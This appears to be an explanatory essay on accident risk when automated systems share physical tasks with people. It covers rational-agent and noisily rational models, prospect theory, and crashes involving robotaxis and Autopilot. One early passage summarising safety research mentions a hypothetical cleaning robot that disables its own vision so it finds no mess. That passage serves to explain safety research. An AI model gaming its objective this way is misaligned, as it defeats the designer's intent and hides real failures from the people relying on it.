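# Accident risk when people and machines share physical tasks: the limits of assuming rational humans

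## Shared physical tasks and the rational-agent assumption

Cars that steer themselves, robot arms at a workbench and automated flight controls all share physical tasks with people. The outcome depends on the person as well as the machine, so engineers design the machine around assumptions about what the person will do. The usual assumption, taken from economics, is that the person picks the best available action, apart from random slips. Psychologists and behavioural economists have found that people also make systematic errors, and the question for safety is whether those errors make accidents more likely than the designers expected.

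Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) open *When Humans Aren't Optimal* with an automated car waiting to turn left across the oncoming lane. A human driver is approaching in that lane, and his light has just turned yellow. If he stops, the car can turn, but if he speeds up and the car turns anyway, they may collide. Kwon and colleagues give the driver a 95 per cent chance of getting through before the red, but they regard stopping as the rational choice because a ticket or a crash is far worse than a short wait. A car whose software assumes that drivers are rational will therefore turn, and may collide with a driver who chooses to risk the light.

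The car and the driver form a human-agent system: a person and a machine that chooses its own actions, working on one task or in one space, so that the outcome depends on both. They need not be cooperating. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, write the dependence as a feedback loop. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $a^M_t$ the machine's action and $a^H_t$ the person's. Then

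$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\, a^M_t,\, a^H_t).$$

The person also changes their behavior in response to what the machine does, which Bajcsy and Fisac model with a second equation for the person's internal state. An engineer who knows everything about $a^M_t$ still cannot tell whether the next state is safe, because that also depends on what the person does. For example, a left turn that is harmless if the driver of an approaching car brakes can be deadly if that driver accelerates.

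### Accidents and misuse

An accident is unintended harm caused by a system's operation, while misuse here means harm that someone intended. If the turning car hits the oncoming driver because its software predicted that he would stop, the crash is an accident, but it is misuse if somebody takes over the controls to ram him. A crash that happens because a driver is reading his phone while the car steers is also an accident. People call this misuse too, since he is using the car in a way its maker forbids, but he means no harm.

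AI safety researchers took much of their vocabulary for accidents from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer has an objective or task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. It distinguishes accidents from security, privacy, fairness and abuse (an attacker's use of a machine-learning system to hurt people), and sorts them by where in the design process things go wrong. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The designer may specify the wrong objective, so that the robot knocks over a vase to clean faster, or disables its own vision and so finds no mess. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. The robot may also go wrong in learning, by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet or applying what it learned in the office to a factory floor.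 None of the five research problems drawn from these cases concerns a person beside the robot who makes mistakes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 list with a broader 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which added monitoring and the larger system around a model. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the 2016 categories with real crashes and concluded that investigators rarely blame a technical malfunction alone.

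### The idealised rational agent

An idealised rational agent has consistent preferences, uses evidence correctly and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. If action $a$ can lead to outcomes $1, \dots, K$, where outcome $k$ has probability $p_k(a)$ and utility $u_k(a)$, then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(a)\, u_k(a),$$

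and the agent picks the $a$ for which this sum is largest.

Take the driver at the yellow light again, with a story from Kwon and colleagues: he is returning a rental car, running the red means a 500-dollar ticket, and stopping makes him late, for which he pays a fee. Suppose the fee is 100 dollars, and count utility in dollars. If the light has a 5 per cent chance of turning red before he gets through,

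$$EU(\text{accelerate}) = 0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times (-500) = -25, \qquad EU(\text{stop}) = -100.$$

A rational driver speeds up if the chance of a red light is below 20 per cent and stops if it is higher. At 95 per cent, for example, accelerating has an expected value of −475, so he stops.

The rational choice also depends on costs beyond the ticket. If running the red might end in a crash, and the driver puts the full cost at 10,000 dollars, then a 5 per cent chance of running it gives accelerating an expected cost of 500 dollars. That is more than the 100-dollar fee for stopping, so he should stop. The break-even cost is 2,000 dollars. This is how Kwon and colleagues can call stopping rational in their opening example and accelerating rational in the rental-car version, even though the chance is 5 per cent in both. To predict what a rational driver will do, the software therefore also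 needs to know his stakes, which it cannot observe directly.

People do not really calculate like this, because their time, information and attention are limited, which economists call bounded rationality. Roboticists often use a noisily rational model instead, in which people make random errors but are more likely to choose better actions. However, the best action is still the most likely one under either model, as the Stanford AI Lab points out in its summary of the yellow-light work.

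### Where the assumption enters a design

Designers rely on an assumption about the person when the machine predicts the person's next action, when the person has to catch the machine's failures, and when the machine uses the person's actions to infer what they want.

On 3 June 2022, a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise was turning left as another car came towards it at about 40 miles an hour in a right-turn and bus lane with a limit of 25. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the robotaxi's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other car instead went straight on and struck the robotaxi's right rear. *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (McFarland, 2022) reported major damage and minor injuries to passengers.

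Cruise answered that this was one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, and that police put most of the blame on the other driver. Both points are fair, but they concern how common the problem is and who is liable, not the quality of the prediction. The software predicted the driver's path from the lane, and someone already well over the speed limit may well ignore lane markings too. Cruise disabled such turns across its fleet until it had new software in place.

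The Cruise software had overestimated a driver's respect for the rules. In a Las Vegas crash on 8 April 2025, software from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, made the opposite mistake and underestimated a driver's willingness to yield. A car crept towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi, which slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would keep moving forward. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the driver had stopped to let the robotaxi pass. The two vehicles collided, without injuries. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction", a fault it found only at speeds above 40 miles an hour. It recalled the software on 270 vehicles. Neither company described on its recall form the kind of model that made the prediction, so the two crashes are evidence that a wrong forecast of a person's behaviour can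 cause an accident, but not that the forecast came from assuming the person was rational.

The second dependence is harder to spot because nobody writes it as an equation. It arises whenever an engineer accepts a system that may miss a white truck, on the grounds that the driver will see it. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla steering itself on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The car did not warn the driver or brake, and the driver did not act either. Raji and Dobbe report that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, named overreliance on automation among the causes and found that monitoring the driver through the steering wheel was a poor way to keep the driver engaged.

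In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road while its operator was looking at a phone. As a second safeguard, Uber's managers could review how operators behaved, but they rarely did, and the board faulted the company's safety culture. Raji and Dobbe conclude that in both crashes the safety feature existed but the people it depended on were not engaged with it.

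Companies still use the same arrangement. In May 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Avride over 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which involved an injury. Federal investigators saw videos of the cars merging into neighbouring lanes or vehicles, failing to slow behind traffic and hitting stationary objects, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). Avride told Carrier Management (2026) that a trained safety operator was on board in every case, that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users set off many of the crashes. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride later reported 21 incidents and acknowledged that its software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence".

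These counts do not give a failure rate for human supervisors. Companies must report certain crashes to the regulator, and a count of those crashes leaves out every occasion when an operator grabbed the wheel in time. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, reviewed such reports for NHTSA and offered only descriptive statistics, with no safety claims. The Avride crashes do show that having a trained person in the seat does not prevent every collision.

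The remaining use of the assumption is to work backwards through the expected-utility formula, from the driver's action to the costs that would make that action the best one. Roboticists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and Kwon and colleagues list it among the methods that commonly rest on the noisily rational model. Suppose a car's sensors record our rental driver stopping at a light with a 5 per cent chance of turning red. If he is rational and knows the odds, he must put the cost of running the red at more than 2,000 dollars, since $0.05 \times c > 100$ only when $c > 2000$. But if he thinks the chance is 30 per cent, any cost above about 333 dollars explains the stop, and the ticket alone is enough. So he may be strongly averse to running red lights, or he may overestimate the chance that the light will turn red, and he will behave differently in the two cases once a countdown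 timer shows him the true odds. Software that settles on the wrong explanation will base its later decisions about him on that mistake.

### The argument and its disputed premises

The case for expecting extra accidents can be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. A machine that shares a task with a person must act on some assumption about what the person will do.
2. The usual assumption is that the person takes the best action, perhaps with random error.
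3. People depart from the best action systematically, often where events are rare, risky or hurried.
4. Where such a departure coincides with a hazard, a safety margin that the designer counted on is missing.

So accident risk is higher than the design estimate.

The risk depends heavily on whether human lapses coincide with machine failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's automation meets something it cannot handle once in 10,000 hours, and that the driver is inattentive 1 per cent of the time. If the lapses fall at random, a failure goes uncaught once in a million hours. If they cluster on the kind of road where the automation fails, so that the driver misses one failure in five, a failure goes uncaught once in 50,000 hours. That is twenty times as often, yet the overall lapse rate can still be 1 per cent, so a designer who measured only the average would not detect the increase.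 The conclusion compares the true risk with the designers' estimate, so a machine can be riskier than they estimated and still safer than a person working alone.

Engineers who plan for the worst case dispute premise 1. They treat the person as an opponent in a game and look for machine actions that are safe whatever the opponent does, which seems to remove the need for any theory of people. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that such an analysis still includes limits, such as the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply in collision avoidance. These limits belong to the operational design domain, the stated conditions and behaviour under which the system should be safe. Whether or not they count as an assumption about the person, the method can make machines too cautious. A car that waits for every driver who could conceivably speed up, for example, may wait a very long time.

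Premise 2 may be going out of date. In 2020 Kwon and colleagues described the noisily rational model as extremely popular in robotics. By 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac reported, generative models trained on human behaviour had come to dominate motion prediction for automated driving. Such a model can reproduce a bias that nobody has identified, if the bias appears often enough in the data. That condition seems least likely to hold in rare and hurried situations. Better prediction also doesn't help a design that relies on a watching driver to handle the machine's failures, so the premise may hold for one part of a car but not another.

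Few researchers would deny premise 3 outright, but they don't yet know how far results from surveys and small-stakes games apply to a driver who finds a truck blocking the road.

The problem with premise 4 is that people sometimes depart from the best action in the direction of caution. In the yellow-light survey, most people stopped even when accelerating was the better bet, and a car that wrongly expects such drivers to keep going loses a few seconds at the junction. But the driver in Las Vegas had also stopped, and the robotaxi, which steered as if the car would keep moving, hit it.

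## Bounded rationality, systematic bias and random error

A driver who stops at a yellow light he should have driven through may have made a random error, he may stop at every yellow light, or he may not have had time to work out the odds. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same stop, but they lead to different predictions about what he will do at the next yellow light.

Bounded rationality refers to the limits under which people decide, such as having too little time or computing power to work out the odds. It does not specify which mistakes they will make. A systematic bias is a departure from the rational choice in a predictable direction in a given kind of situation. For example, drivers who overestimate the chance of a red light will stop too often at all such lights. Random errors have no such pattern, so a slip at one light does not help predict errors at the next.

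Limits on thinking can produce random or systematic errors. A driver with half a second to judge a gap in traffic may guess, and his guesses will scatter. If he uses a rule of thumb instead, his mistakes will tend to go in the same direction. *Limited or Biased* (2022), which models investors, calls random errors "bounded" and systematic ones "biased". That usage makes it easy to miss that the shortcuts people take to save effort also cause bias.

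### Searching until something is good enough

Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that the rational agent of economics has to put a value on every possible outcome, rank them all and know their probabilities. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler procedure, now called satisficing, in which a person looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough to meet a threshold called the aspiration level.

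In Simon's example, a man selling his house regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. He would prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000, but offers often come one after another, and he has to answer each before he sees the next.

Simon shows how to find the best acceptance price for each day by working backwards from the last. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars. On the last day he must accept whatever he is offered, which is 15,000 on average. So on the second day he should refuse anything below 15,000. Half the time he then sells for an average of 17,500, and half the time he waits and gets an average of 15,000, which makes 16,250 overall. So on the first day he should refuse anything below 16,250. A satisficer who wants at least 15,000 and is offered 15,500 on the first day will accept, and gives up 750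 dollars on average.

To do better, the seller would have needed the probabilities of all the later offers, which a real seller rarely has. Simon expected him to start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust. Accepting a good enough option can also save a lot of effort. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ sequences, and that a player who looks only for a clearly good move needs to examine fewer than 100.

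Simon also suggested that the aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A driver waiting to turn across heavy traffic may at first want a gap of seven seconds, but settle for five after two minutes without one. An automated car designed to assume that he will wait for seven seconds will fail to predict his turn, although its software could learn how the gap a driver accepts changes with time spent waiting.

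### The noisily rational model and its limit

The noisily rational model makes a different simplification. The person knows what each action is worth to him, but doesn't reliably pick the best one. If $V(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$, the model gives it the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, V(a'))},$$

where the sum runs over every action on the list. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, however bad it is. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to 1, and the person becomes an idealised rational agent. Between two actions, only the difference in value matters:

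$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \exp\big(\beta\,[V(a) - V(b)]\big).$$

With β at 0.1 per dollar, an option worth 10 dollars more is about 2.7 times as likely.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions a derivation of the formula in which people must spend energy to find out which option is best, so the model can describe one kind of bounded rationality. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that software inferring goals from actions can tolerate many kinds of error in the noisily rational model, but none in a model that assumes people choose perfectly. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) still assumes that people always act rationally and make no mistakes, and lists this among its limitations.

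To see what random error cannot explain, take a choice that Kwon and colleagues use: 100 dollars for certain, or an 80 per cent chance of 130 dollars. The gamble has an expected value of 104 dollars, so it is the better option by 4 dollars. The model then gives

$$P(\text{sure}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(4\beta)}.$$

With β at 0.1 per dollar, the probability of taking the sure 100 dollars is about 40 per cent. It is exactly 50 per cent at β = 0 and falls as β increases, so no β of zero or more can account for people's tendency to take the sure money.

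Suppose that 70 per cent of them do. Software that fits β to their choices will estimate it at zero, where the model predicts 50 per cent, the closest it can get to 70. With 10,000 choices instead of 100, the estimate will be more certain, but the prediction will still be wrong by 20 percentage points. More data cannot correct this error because the human model is misspecified, meaning that no value of β reproduces what people do.

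The fitted β = 0 also wrongly implies that people are indifferent between a certain 100 dollars and a certain 130 dollars. Allowing a negative β makes this prediction worse. A β of about −0.21 per dollar reproduces the sure option's 70 per cent share, but it also predicts that fewer than one person in 500 would choose a certain 130 dollars over a certain 100.

Choosing a sure 100 dollars over an 80% chance of 130 dollars can be rational if $V$ measures utility, because an extra dollar may matter less to someone who already has a hundred. If utility is the square root of the money, the sure option is worth 10 and the gamble only $0.8 \times \sqrt{130} \approx 9.1$, so the model can easily fit this choice. The example is therefore a problem only for software that has the person's values wrong, for instance by counting them in dollars. However, some other patterns of choice do not fit any utility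 curve, and psychologists developed prospect theory to describe them.

A more flexible β doesn't remove the limit either. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant with a function β(s) that depends on the situation. Software could then expect more slips on a dull motorway than in a busy town, which would help with lapses that cluster. But as long as β(s) is never negative, the worse of two options stays at or below 50 per cent in every situation. (Some planners instead lower β when a person surprises them, as a measure of how far to trust the model.)

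Another weakness of the formula is that it gives no probability to actions left off its list. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. Many tried to invent an option that the problem did not allow. A driver who swerves onto the pavement to escape a bad choice at a junction does much the same.

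### Errors that repeat

Engineers often guard against human error by having someone look twice. Suppose a driver glances down the road twice before pulling out, and each glance misses an approaching motorcycle one time in 100. If the misses are random, both glances fail about once in 10,000 times. But if he misses motorcycles because he is looking for something the size of a car, both glances will usually fail together, and the rate stays close to one in 100. A second person with the same habit doesn't help much either. The average error rate per glance is the same in both cases, so, as with lapses that cluster where the automation fails, it can't be used to tell them apart.

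A repeated error has the advantage that a machine can learn it. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who could walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but for four days he takes A. If the software already knows what he values, the noisily rational model treats each day's choice as independent, so its forecast for the fifth day is the same as for the first. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to whole policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Each policy $\pi$ gets a starting probability proportional to $\exp(\beta J(\pi))$, where $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward, and the software updates these probabilities as it observes the person's choices.

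A simplified case with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose some people take A on 90 per cent of days and everyone else takes it on 10 per cent. The software starts with a 20 per cent probability that our walker favours A, so its forecast for A on the first day is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 26$ per cent. Each day he takes A multiplies the odds that he favours it by nine. After four such days, the odds have moved from 4 to 1 against to about 1,640 to 1 in favour, and the forecast for A is nearly 90 per cent. A model of independent slips would still forecast 26 per cent.

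Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on records of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. In all three kitchens, the noisily rational model predicted a player's next move no better than random guessing. The model of whole policies did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. This is strong evidence that real people's errors repeat, but the software knew the game's goal, and the model of whole policies also assumes that people are close to optimal. Learning a driver's habits by observation is also little use to a car that meets that driver only once, for a few seconds at a junction.

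### Whether the biases are mistakes

Many psychologists would object to calling these habits errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that we should judge a rule of thumb by how well it fits the environment in which people use it, a view known as ecological rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the idea with birds. Where many insects are on plants and few are in the air, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that hunts in flight.

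Simple rules can even outperform sophisticated ones. Gigerenzer's group compared linear regression, which estimates a weight for every clue, with a tally of the clues for and against. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tally often predicted new cases better when the original sample was small. Weights estimated from a few cases partly reflect chance features of those cases, and a tally avoids this error because it doesn't estimate weights. By the same reasoning, a driver who stops at every yellow light may do better over the years than one who tries to calculate in half a second whether to stop and does it badly.

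Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend such habits by counting the cost of thinking. Their resource-rational analysis looks for the procedure $h$ that gives the best result after subtracting that cost:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(\mathbb{E}[U(h)] - \mathbb{E}[C(h)]\big),$$

where $U(h)$ is the utility of the action to which the procedure leads and $C(h)$ the cost of the time and effort it takes. The statistician Leonard Savage had an example that makes the point well. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to be perfectly rational, but this would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, describe a closely related standard, bounded optimality, under which an agent must do at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources.

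Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior Part II*, describe an experiment in which 200 online participants chose between gambles and could gather more information at a cost. As the resource-rational model had predicted, participants relied more on simple rules when one outcome was much likelier than the others and when little was at stake. They took more time and effort when the stakes were high. If that holds outside the laboratory, people should be most careful where an error would do the most harm, which would weaken the case for expecting extra accidents. But they have to know that the stakes are high, and usually nothing at the start of the day warns them that a machine will fail.

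Much of this dispute is about which standard of rationality to apply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* groups Simon and Gigerenzer with those who would change the standard to suit limited minds, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with those who keep it and find that people fall short. A machine sharing a task with someone has to predict their behaviour correctly whichever standard is used to judge it. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) support this. When software inferred what simulated people wanted, wrongly assuming that they were noisily rational harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some kinds of irrationality made the inference easier when the software modelled them correctly.

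Suppose a worker must confirm that a robot arm has locked before he reaches past it. The check takes 20 seconds, and he has mostly stopped doing it because he never found a fault in 2,000 checks. If his time is worth 30 dollars an hour, each check costs about 17 cents. Assume that an injury counts as a loss of 500,000 dollars, that the check always finds a failed lock, and that reaching past a failed lock always causes an injury. Skipping the check is then the better choice if the lock fails less than once in three million times.

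In one factory the lock fails once in 10 million times. Skipping the check costs 5 cents on average and saves 17 cents, so it is sensible. In another factory the lock fails once in 100,000 times, and skipping the check costs 5 dollars on average for the same saving. But a worker there still has a 98 per cent chance of seeing 2,000 clean checks in a row. The two workers have almost certainly had the same experience, so we should expect them to behave alike.

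Given the true failure rates and a β of 1 per dollar, the noisily rational model predicts that the worker in the safer factory will skip the check 53 per cent of the time, and the worker in the more dangerous one less than 1 per cent of the time. If both actually skip it 90 per cent of the time, the model is much less accurate for the more dangerous factory, where injuries will be more than 100 times as frequent as it predicts.

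The model would predict the skipping in both factories if it used the worker's own estimate of the failure rate instead of the true one, but the designer would have to know how 2,000 clean checks have changed that estimate. The objectors can help designers here, because a theory of why a habit makes sense to a worker also predicts when the habit will change. For example, a resource-rational worker would check more often if the check took only two seconds. The objectors' defence is weaker when the machine changes, because a habit that suited the old arm may carry over to a new one with a worse lock, and nothing will happen to correct it for a long time.

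### Predicting choices from large datasets

Where theories of choice fall short, one could try to learn human behaviour from many examples. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on people's choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier studies had collected. They constrained some of the networks to the form of a classical theory, such as expected utility or prospect theory. The classical theories accounted for much of the behaviour, but a model that let people treat payoffs and probabilities differently from one pair to another predicted better. So even for choices this simple, there seems to be no single correction to the rational model that a designer could apply everywhere.

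Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) went much further in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They gave Llama, Meta's language model, additional training on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did. Its predictions also remained accurate when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure.

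Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, respond that a model can match people's choices without working as people do. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people typically recall about seven. This difference matters a good deal for accidents, though not for many other uses. Designers often need to predict the limits of memory and attention, and a model without those limits may predict wrongly just when a person is overloaded. Both datasets also come from people answering questions in experiments, most of whom had nothing to fear from a wrong answer, so the doubt about applying such results to the road holds for these datasets too.

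## How people weigh risks, gains and losses

Some choices do not fit any utility curve. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), 156 money managers at a workshop chose between bets on how much the Dow Jones share index would change by the next day's close. The table gives the payoffs in dollars and the proportion of managers who chose each bet.

| | Change below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points | Chosen by |
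|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, bet A | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 68% |
| First problem, bet B | 25,000 | 0 | 75,000 | 32% |
| Second problem, bet C | 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 23% |
| Second problem, bet D | 0 | 0 | 75,000 | 77% |

The two problems differ only in what the bets pay for a change below 30 points, and within each problem both bets pay the same amount for such a change. That payment adds equally to both expected utilities, so a manager who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D, however he values extra money. But 53 per cent chose A and then D. Random error can't explain this either, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both problems. Under the noisily rational model, A and C should therefore be chosen equally often for any β, but 68 per cent chose A and 23 per cent chose C.

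The managers seem to have given extra weight to certainty. Choosing B over A means giving up a safe bet, whereas neither C nor D is safe. Tversky and Kahneman developed cumulative prospect theory to explain this and several similar patterns. The theory is meant to describe how people choose, not to recommend that they choose that way.

### The reference point, the value curve and the weights

Prospect theory changes both parts of the expected-utility formula. It assumes that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than valuing their total wealth, and that they multiply these values by decision weights instead of probabilities.

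The driver of the rental car pays a 100-dollar fee if he stops and a 500-dollar ticket if he runs a red light. If he compares each outcome with arriving on time, the fee and the ticket are both losses. If he already counts the 100 dollars as lost, getting through the light is a gain of 100 dollars. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory predicts which comparison a person will make.

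Once the reference point is fixed, a gain or loss of $x$ has the value

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\eta} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate was 0.88 for both exponents, $\alpha$ and $\eta$. Because the exponents are below 1, sensitivity diminishes with distance from the reference point, and doubling a gain makes it worth only about 1.84 times as much. The multiplier $\lambda$ represents loss aversion, and its median of 2.25 means that a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. In their experiment, people typically accepted an even chance of losing 50 dollars only if they stood to win about 101.

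The decision weights come from two curves, one for gains and one for losses:

$$w^{+}(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad w^{-}(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}}.$$

The median estimates were $\gamma = 0.61$ and $\delta = 0.69$, which give these weights:

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
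| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 20% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 80% | 61% | 67% |
| 95% | 79% | 85% |

People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. This helps to explain why they prefer a sure 100 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of 130. The sure sum has a subjective value of $100^{0.88} \approx 57.5$. The 80 per cent chance gets a weight of only 0.607, so the gamble has a value of $0.607 \times 130^{0.88} \approx 44.0$, the same as about 74 dollars for certain.

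With more than two outcomes, the weight of each also depends on its rank, which is why the theory has "cumulative" in its name. If the gains run from the smallest, $x_1$, to the largest, $x_n$, the weight of gain $i$ is

$$\pi_i = w^{+}(p_i + \dots + p_n) - w^{+}(p_{i+1} + \dots + p_n).$$

For losses, the same calculation starts from the worst loss. The total value is the sum of $\pi_i\, v(x_i)$ over all gains and losses. Transforming cumulative probabilities in this way keeps the theory from predicting that people will choose an option that is plainly worse than another, as the original 1979 version could.

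Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the method with a die. You roll it once and receive that many dollars if the number is even, or pay that many if it is odd. Each face has a probability of 16.7 per cent, but with the median parameters the best outcome, winning 6 dollars, gets a weight of 23.9 per cent, and the worst, losing 5 dollars, gets 23.1 per cent. Winning 4 dollars gets 9.7 per cent and winning 2 dollars gets 8.5 per cent. The gains are worth 1.64 and the losses −3.08, so the theory predicts that people will refuse the game even though it pays them 50 cents on average.

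Kwon and colleagues use the theory to predict people's choices. They rescale the weights to sum to 1 and put the resulting total into the exponential formula of the noisily rational model. In the combined model, people still make random errors, but the action they choose most often can have a lower expected value than another action.

### Applying the theory to a yellow light

The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who compared gambles with sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. Their choices followed a fourfold pattern. When the chance of a gain was 10 per cent or less, they gambled in 78 per cent of cases, and when it was at least 50 per cent, they took the sure gain in 88 per cent. With losses they did the reverse, accepting a sure loss in 80 per cent of cases to avoid a small chance of a bigger one, but gambling in 87 per cent when the bigger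 loss was likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

Suppose our driver judges every outcome against arriving on time. If the light has a 5 per cent chance of turning red, the risk of a 500-dollar ticket costs him 25 dollars on average but feels as bad as a certain loss of about 41. He will therefore stop and pay a 30-dollar late fee, although accelerating would cost him less on average. If the light has a 95 per cent chance of turning red, the risk costs him 475 dollars on average but feels like a certain loss of about 416. With a late fee of 450 dollars, he should stop because that costs less on average, but the theory predicts that he will accelerate.

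This second case is the dangerous one for a car waiting to turn across his lane. It also differs from Kwon and colleagues' opening story, in which the driver takes a small risk of something terrible. Under the median parameters, a 5 per cent chance of losing 10,000 dollars feels like a certain loss of about 826 dollars, although the average loss is 500. That makes the driver in the story more likely to stop than a rational driver would be, so the parameters can't explain why he runs the light.

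The reference point can reverse the prediction too. Put the late fee back at 100 dollars and the chance of red at 5 per cent. Measured from arriving on time, stopping is worth −129.5 and accelerating −59.5, so he accelerates. If he has already written off the fee, stopping is worth 0. Accelerating then combines a likely gain of 100 dollars with a small chance of losing another 400:

$$0.793 \times 100^{0.88} - 2.25 \times 0.111 \times 400^{0.88} \approx 45.6 - 48.9 = -3.2.$$

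So he stops, even though the money and odds are the same as before. Even if a car could measure this driver's parameters exactly, predicting his choice would still require knowing how he was thinking about the fee.

### Replications and the limits of the formula

The main patterns of prospect theory have replicated well, although psychologists have failed to replicate many other well-known findings in recent years. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. With the countries pooled, 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions came out as they had in 1979. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the choices, and expected utility for less than half. However, most effects were smaller than in the original study, and many people showed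 only some of them.

The weakest result was the reversal between gains and losses, in which people who are cautious about a gain will gamble to avoid a loss. It appeared in 73 per cent of the tests across questions and countries, while the other effects appeared consistently in every country. A designer who uses the theory to predict that drivers will gamble on a nearly red light therefore depends on its least reliable part. The replication tested the direction of people's choices, not the 1992 formulas or their parameters.

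There is good evidence that high stakes alone don't stop people from overweighting small chances, at least in gambles over money with stated odds. Tversky and Kahneman answer the objection that people would choose more carefully with more at stake by citing experiments that Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran in Beijing. The best-paid students earned about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. These students still valued a 5 per cent chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

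The formula gives little guidance on most machine failures, because their probabilities are far below 5 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fitted well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, but warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. For a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a weight of about 17 in 10,000. An engineer who relied on this weight would expect people to be far too careful about a failure they may ignore.

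A machine also cannot easily learn how cautious someone is in general. The average correlation between students' caution about likely gains and their caution about likely losses was close to zero. Even when the same student valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation was only 0.55. Software that had recorded a driver refusing risky gains could therefore predict little about how he would behave when running late.

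### The yellow-light survey

Kwon and colleagues tested their risk-aware model, cumulative prospect theory with random error, on 30 people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant imagined driving the rental car and chose whether to accelerate or stop. The chance of a red light was either 5 or 95 per cent. Participants either learned nothing about this chance, read the percentage, or read a record of earlier cars, such as 380 that had accelerated, 19 of which got a red light. They answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

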